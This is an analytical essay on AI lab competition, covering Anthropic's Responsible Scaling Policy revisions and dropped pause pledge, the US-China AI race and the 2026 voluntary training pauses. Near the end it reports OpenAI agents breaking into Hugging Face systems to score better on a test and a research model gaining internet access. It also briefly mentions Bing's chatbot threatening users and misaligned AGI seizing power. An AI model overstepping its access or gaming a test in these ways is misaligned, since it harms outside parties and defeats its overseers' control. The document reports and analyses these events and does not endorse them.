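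But the same dates suggest that one company's decision changed the speed of the industry. Google announced a chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, using a model it had held back for 21 months. It already knew how to build a chatbot, but it had become more willing to release one. Before ChatGPT, Google could have launched but chose not to, so premise 1 of the replaceability argument was true of Google and premise 2 was false. OpenAI's launch made both true. Character.AI and Meta had released public chatbots without provoking a similar response, so not just any release would have had this effect.

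Without ChatGPT, the boom would most likely have started with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI had kept to its plan for GPT-4, the delay would probably have been three or four months. If it had held back GPT-4 as well, the delay could have been much longer, because Google had shown no sign of hurrying and Anthropic said it released Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Altman's effect on the timing was therefore small if the alternative was a short delay, but possibly large if the alternative was a different release policy.

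Google's restraint also affected timing. Nobody else released a comparable chatbot for about eighteen months after LaMDA's debut, which is a long time in this industry. The delay formula would predict such a gap for a company whose rivals were either well behind or unwilling to launch. Anthropic's refusal delayed the public arrival of good chatbots by a few months at most, and neither refusal prevented it.

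Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots, which affected who controlled the leading one. OpenAI gained the best-known consumer product in AI and the investment that came with it, and Anthropic's founders had unintentionally helped the company they had left to release first. The decisions affected safety mostly through the rush that followed. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its early users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, after which Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Google had cited the risk of such embarrassments as its reason for holding LaMDA back.

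## Do public safety promises survive competition?

Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 without announcing the decision, so OpenAI's leaders could not take it into account. Unlike a private decision, a public promise can make it harder for a leader to change course, because breaking it would damage trust. It can also let rivals know what the lab will do, which may give them less reason to hurry. People in AI policy often compare such promises to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

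How firmly a safety promise holds depends on how much a lab would lose by breaking it. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a careful lab gets 4 if its rival is careful and 0 if its rival is careless, while a careless lab gets 5 or 2. If breaking a promise to be careful also loses the lab 1.5 in trust, the payoffs for carelessness fall to 3.5 and 0.5. The lab then keeps its promise if its rival is careful, because 4 is more than 3.5, but breaks it if its rival is careless, because 0.5 is more than 0. The penalty would have to be above 2 for the lab to keep its promise whatever its rival did.

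A promise with a moderate penalty is therefore conditional in practice, even if it states no condition. It also does not restrain a rival that has promised nothing, since that rival still prefers a payoff of 5 to a payoff of 4. A promise can reassure rivals in a stag hunt, but only if they believe it.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic grouped the safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 because it covered more dangerous models, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

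The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 text broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

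| Version | Effective | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | The promise stays, with a broader exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
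| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause and names two situations in which it will delay |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may also consider pausing in other situations |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold on which its promises to delay depend |

Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company found that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at a reasonable cost. Mowshowitz, a critic, agrees that the policy strengthened safeguards, but only modestly.

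But Anthropic also loosened some requirements shortly before they would have applied. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the changes, came out in the two months before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the model was released. Anthropic says it loosened the requirement covering insiders because the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risks ASL-3 is meant to reduce. That may be correct, but when a company revises a requirement days before it takes effect, outsiders have little reason to think the requirement could ever have stopped the company.

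Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic dropped that commitment nine months later. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments ... if competitors are blazing ahead".

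Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's announcement of the change also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but it can't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was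 "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic would face these problems even without competitors, but it could then wait until it had solved them. Competition therefore makes them a reason to drop the promise.

Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The public could therefore get a misleading picture of the danger.

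The new policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use of Claude. The timing is probably a coincidence, although Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two events in its headline. The military dispute was about two uses of Claude, not this policy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said staff were already discussing something like the new policy in January 2025, a year before Hegseth's order on AI contracts.

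### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

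It promises to delay AI development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
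- **All the competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same strong argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The rule for when Anthropic is well ahead resembles Demis Hassabis's early plan to use DeepMind's lead to work on safety. The rule also fits the race model.

Neither rule covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, a careful lab is two months behind and a careless lab is three months behind. A two-month lead is hardly clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic could therefore go ahead without breaking its policy. This is much like the situation AI executives usually describe when they explain why they cannot stop.

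Much also depends on Anthropic's judgment. It does not define "soon" or "significant", and it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

For less advanced dangers, such as a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, Anthropic promises safeguards but does not promise a delay. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to maintain even those safeguards.

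The policy also sets rules for using the replaceability argument, which Anthropic calls "marginal risk analysis". This is the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' systems pose anyway. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and the steps it has taken to warn the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the official who oversees the policy normally make the decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if marginal risk plays a major part. A chief executive who argues that others would do it anyway therefore needs approval from two bodies that could refuse, although the trust elects most of the board and the two may well agree.

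Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the rules for delay unchanged but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which leaves that decision to whoever is in charge. It also changes the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The second test is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. As a result, the promises to delay will probably take effect later.

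### Rivals' promises had conditions too

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safety requirements depend on what other companies did. OpenAI added its clause in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's clause was in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it published on the day Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

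| Lab | When the clause applies | What the lab may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs do not adopt similar protections | Not adopt some of its own | Nothing specific |
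| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

If every leading lab has such a clause, one careless company can release all of them from their promises. The clauses would then help fulfill Anthropic's prediction that the weakest developer would set the pace. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but the requirement to stay more protective than a rival is easy to meet when that rival has no safeguards.

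A conditional promise can also be more useful than an unconditional one, because a lab that offers to be careful as long as its rivals are gives them a reason to be careful. A stag hunt calls for this kind of offer. But the lab should then start by being careful and stop only when a rival defects. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy worked that way. Williams and Freund observe that version 3 reverses the starting point, because Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic can now continue when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas the old policy required it to stop.

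### Had Anthropic's staff called the policy binding?

Many people outside Anthropic had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Mowshowitz reproduces a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. He also cited Anthropic's commitment to set conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached that level. Anthropic dropped essentially this promise in version 2.1.

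After version 3.0 of the policy came out, Hubinger maintained that he had only said the policy's limits were clearly stated, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but Anthropic had presented the limits as a commitment, so people could reasonably expect the company not to abandon them when they became inconvenient.

Thomas also conceded that the company's tone, much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. His admission is stronger evidence than outsiders' complaints because it went against his employer's interest.

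Mowshowitz compares the episode to an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees said this privately, and some of the people they told made career decisions because of it. Anthropic later built the leading models. In both cases the company benefited from a promise that it afterwards described as weaker than its audience had thought.

### A promise nobody could keep

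Defenders of the change usually argue that an honest statement is better than a promise the company would have broken. Williams and Freund say that once Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because a company that relies on the exception has a reason to understate how much risk it is adding. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, but came to think that its greater openness partly made up for the change.

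They also describe what Anthropic gave up. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, whereas publishing a report that admits a high risk will not cause the same alarm. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

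Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held to account. Mowshowitz largely agrees. Their view is more convincing than simply defending or accusing Anthropic, because a promise can be a mistake and still mislead the people who relied on it.

Non-binding goals can work when they do not slow a company down. On its roadmap, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require holding back a model.

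### Did competition decide, or did people?

Critics who expected the promise to fail see the change as proof that competition decides whether such promises are kept. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to take an expensive precaution later had broken its promise when the time came. He made one exception for Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with an ethics board, though Google then failed to honour its side of the deal. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently expressed the view that no company can slow down alone.

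But by Anthropic's own account, no careless rival was yet setting the pace, and it kept all its existing safeguards. The old policy already had an exception that allowed Anthropic to go ahead if a careless rival caught up, so the kind of competition it feared cannot fully explain why it had to rewrite the policy. The change mattered most in cases the exception did not cover, where Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability first, could not tell what its rivals were doing, or could not build the required safeguards at all.

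Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the promise, led the work on version 3.0, and Amodei and the directors approved it. They could have waited to change the promise until a rival forced the issue, as Yudkowsky's critics might have hoped, or kept it for models that no competitor was close to matching. Even a smaller change, such as the minimum budget for the safety goals that Williams and Freund suggest, would have bound the company more tightly at little cost.

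Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the promise and when it dropped it, so his personal caution was not enough to preserve it. A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under different leaders, had reserved the right to relax their own requirements. This similarity is evidence that most people likely to run a frontier lab would refuse to bind themselves unconditionally, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do in a particular case. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real cost. In November, the company postponed its next training run by six weeks as a precaution, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

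The penalty for breaking the promise seems to have been small. Anthropic lost the confidence of some people who had defended it, but investors bought a record amount of its shares nine months later. Its rules also made the promise easy to withdraw. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore propose weakening a promise that was meant to bind him. California's law does not solve this problem, because it largely lets a developer decide when, if ever, its own framework calls for a pause.

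## Does rivalry with China fix the choices of American lab leaders?

Anthropic cited competitors in general when it explained why it ended its promise to pause. In Washington, executives and officials usually name China as the competitor. They argue that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs will reach dangerous capabilities first, and that this would be worse than American labs doing so.

This goes further than the basic replaceability argument, because here restraint changes who controls AI, and for the worse. The argument therefore contradicts premise 3, that another lab would put the result in much the same hands, and it needs four assumptions of its own:

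1. Whoever first reaches some level of AI gains lasting power over everyone else.
2. China is trying to get there first.
3. Chinese labs are close enough behind to win if American labs slow down.
4. The two countries cannot agree to slow down together.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing and argues against it. Supporters of racing claim that the first country to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. AGI could do most work and speed up research, and the resulting economic superiority would become military superiority. If an authoritarian state won, it might make its rule permanent. Supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would also slow safety research.

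The paper presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. Racing therefore gives it a higher score whatever the other country does.

American politicians of both parties talk this way. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Vice President Vance's fear that after a pause Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth accepted the cost openly when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend.)

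A more modest argument for racing holds even if the race has no end point. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If American labs are six months ahead, American companies have about six months to find and repair weaknesses before a Chinese model of the same strength can exploit them. A slowdown in the United States alone would shorten that period.

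This is the best argument for racing because it requires only that a lead be useful for a while. But the lead protects people only if defenders get the new model before attackers do. Anthropic gave defenders access first when it kept Mythos from general release. A lab that sells such a model to everyone at once gives up much of that protection, so the head of the lab still has an important choice about how to release it.

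### Is there a finish line?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the word "race" misleads people. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but military competition in AI has no such endpoint. In their view, a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, or by crippling or threatening it so badly that it never did AI research again. Officials who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these.

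Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lab that speeds up helps its competitors speed up too. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it revealed little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They admit that countries have kept some leads for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI research spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs.

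The main difficulty for Arbel and Tokson's view is that recursive self-improvement might make a short lead permanent. They reply that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would still limit growth. That is a reasonable guess based on other technologies, but nobody has observed recursive self-improvement in its full form, so they have shown that a permanent lead is doubtful, not that it is impossible.

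### What the winner would win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that the race has a finish line, and still conclude that racing is a mistake. A racing country puts speed ahead of caution, which raises several separate risks. AGI with the wrong goals might take power from everyone, including the country that built it. Whoever controls an obedient AGI could misuse it. A rival that expected to lose might start a war first. Repeated disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapsed, or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. These risks depend on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one of them still has to answer the others.

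Their payoffs can show how such risks change the game, although they warn that only the order of the numbers matters. Suppose that if either side races, there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A country that races alone then expects 4(1 − *r*), which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint if *r* is above 25%. Above that level, holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, as in Grace's game. If *r* is 40%, a country does better by holding back when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

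Two of the same authors later took the argument further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) describes three dangers for the United States: losing the race, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. It covers war in the most detail. Governments can count each other's missiles but not AI capability, so two sides may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. A government might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed the methods. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unfounded fear could still make a government quick to shoot in a crisis.

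Both papers support the same conclusion, but they share two authors and many assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than two independent assessments. Their argument also depends on how much danger racing adds. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, or that only frontier models can solve it, could accept their reasoning and still want to race.

### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

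The Chinese government's handling of chips gives some support to the claim that reaching superintelligence soon is not its first priority. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the American government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, in order to protect the domestic chip industry. In November Bessent was still describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders. If reaching superintelligence soon were Beijing's first priority, it would probably have let its companies buy every chip on offer.

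Chinese companies have worked much harder than that to keep up. They have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and bought more than a million graphics cards made for gaming and design work. This shows strong commercial competition, which could turn into a national race if their government changed its mind. The evidence also concerns public policy, and outsiders would not know about a secret military project.

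### How far behind are Chinese labs?

Several organisations measure the gap, and their results look inconsistent.

| What is compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The top Chinese and American models in Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 report | 2.7% |
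| The top Chinese and American models on LiveBench, a set of test questions | September 2026 | 3% |

Caixin Global (2026) took the Stanford figure as a sign that the gap between the US and China had largely closed. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on that benchmark, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

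A gap of a few per cent can represent many months of work. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 points on average in 2026, or about 5% of a leading model's score. OpenAI needed about eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A leader considering a delay wants to know how long a follower needs to catch up, and a percentage gap is a poor measure of that.

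The newest estimates that measure the gap in months put Chinese models a little over half a year behind American ones. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that publishes a podcast about AI risk, says the best Chinese models match American ones from six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months and warns that it could widen to nine. Epoch AI's shorter figure for open-weight models doesn't compare countries, but Chinese labs release most of their best models with open weights, so the real gap may have been nearer four months for part of 2026.

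Informed people quickly change their minds about how far the United States is ahead in AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Within weeks, The Next Web (2026) reported, he said the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was as good as those then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both statements can be true, because American labs may have stronger unreleased models.

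### What Chinese labs get from American ones

Chinese labs depend on American chips to compete. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and that by the end of 2027 about two-thirds of China's will come from American chips. Renting is Chinese labs' largest source of these chips. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and bring it home.

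Researchers estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind the United States, twice the measured gap. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a lab asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, a research group, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic has an interest in stricter rules against distillation, but the practice is common enough that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

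This dependence affects how long American labs could pause. By the delay formula, labs that are six and a half months ahead could pause for that long without being overtaken, or for 13 months if half their followers' progress depended on them. The 13-month figure is probably too high, since Chinese labs could keep copying existing models during the pause. But copying cannot take them beyond those models, so they would have to rely on their own computing power once they caught up.

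Other Chinese strengths would do little to change this within a year. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, argues that abundant electricity cannot replace advanced chips. She also notes that 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025.

The American government can widen the country's lead over China, and on 16 November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected at once, and such rules make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach. Chip restrictions probably increase enmity as well as the lead, so under the race model they don't necessarily let labs be more cautious.

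### Can the two governments agree?

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, even though a meeting in Switzerland earlier that year had failed. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the meeting failed because the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls. After the November agreement, talks lapsed until Anthropic disclosed Mythos, which alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

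When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

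The channel is still mostly a plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents and then decide which ones warrant a warning. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

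Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

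None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. So the fourth assumption is true of a joint slowdown today, but it is a poor prediction of what the two governments will do later. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, a Washington policy expert, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, but four months later the two governments agreed to a dialogue.

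### How much room this leaves a lab's leader

Other American companies usually constrain a single American lab more than China does. If Anthropic or OpenAI paused alone, another American company would probably overtake it within weeks or a few months, long before a Chinese one did. Rivalry with China is therefore a poor reason for a chief executive to give when explaining why his own company cannot pause.

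The argument has more force against a slowdown by all the American labs together, whether through an agreement or a law. Amodei accepts this version. In a September essay that Qian quotes, he wrote that the American lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down. Within that limit, on current estimates, American labs could still together delay their models by around six months, or test each one for several weeks longer, and remain level with China or ahead. A delay that used up the whole lead would leave no lead for the defensive purposes Bessent has in mind, so a cautious government would stop earlier.

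Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. Without one, people can cite competition with China to reject any proposal to slow down, however large the American lead is.

### Do leaders create the rivalry?

American lab leaders did not create the rivalry with China. The United States and the Netherlands began blocking sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and politicians have their own reasons to fear a strong China.

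Technology executives cite the rivalry to support their requests to the government. OpenAI told the government that certain rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would damage American prospects in the race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds behind" and concluded that his company should sell more chips to China. Because executives cite the same danger for such different requests, officials have reason to check each request against the speaker's business interests.

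Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race is self-fulfilling between countries too, because Chinese officials may respond to American investment in ways that seem to confirm American fears. A lab leader who tells Congress that China is about to win adds to that talk. Public evidence can't show how much effect such statements have, but it is probably smaller than the effect of the U.S. government's export controls and plans to win.

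Leaders can also push governments towards talks. Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do gave Washington and Beijing a shared reason to talk, which years of warnings from researchers had not done. The effect may have been accidental, since the company disclosed the model mainly to explain why it was holding it back. Still, a lab that had released the model quietly, or had lacked one so capable, would have given the two governments less reason to meet. A leader less willing than Amodei to publicise his own product's dangers could have delayed the dialogue, though nobody in that position could have changed the rivalry itself.

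## What happened when labs slowed down on their own in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work, although no American law required it and many of their staff had just declared that no company could realistically do so alone. These episodes come close to directly testing the replaceability argument, because outsiders could see which rivals also slowed down and which carried on.

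| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for the means to slow or pause AI development worldwide |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into other companies' systems |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
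| 3 September | OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, and Altman agrees with it |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains internet access, and a second pause follows |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
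| 26 October | Anthropic tells prospective investors that it has delayed its next model |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| By 25 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay on pacing |

### What the employees asked for

In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The day before, OpenAI had said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither company offered to slow down on its own.

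The July letter took the same position, on the premise that no lab can slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which 1,224 people had signed by the next day. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

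Some of the signatories make the decisions they were describing. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A chief executive who signs a statement that competition stops companies from slowing down is partly describing his own choices, and he can test the claim by slowing his own company down.

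By a rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Mowshowitz noticed that only SpaceX's AI business was conspicuously absent. These shares understate support among senior researchers, whom the organisers seem to have approached first. They also suggest that staff at Anthropic would be more sympathetic than staff elsewhere to a leader who slowed down.

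Nate Soares thought the letter was far too mild. The signatories had written that a better future is "not guaranteed", although experts' estimates of the chance of destroying civilization range from a few per cent to above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought this criticism was too harsh, because the vaguer wording had attracted more signatures from influential people.

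### Pauses after security failures

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score better on a test. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI then paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

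On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and began releasing the model two days later. The pause therefore seems to have delayed the release by a couple of weeks, though it may have made the product safer.

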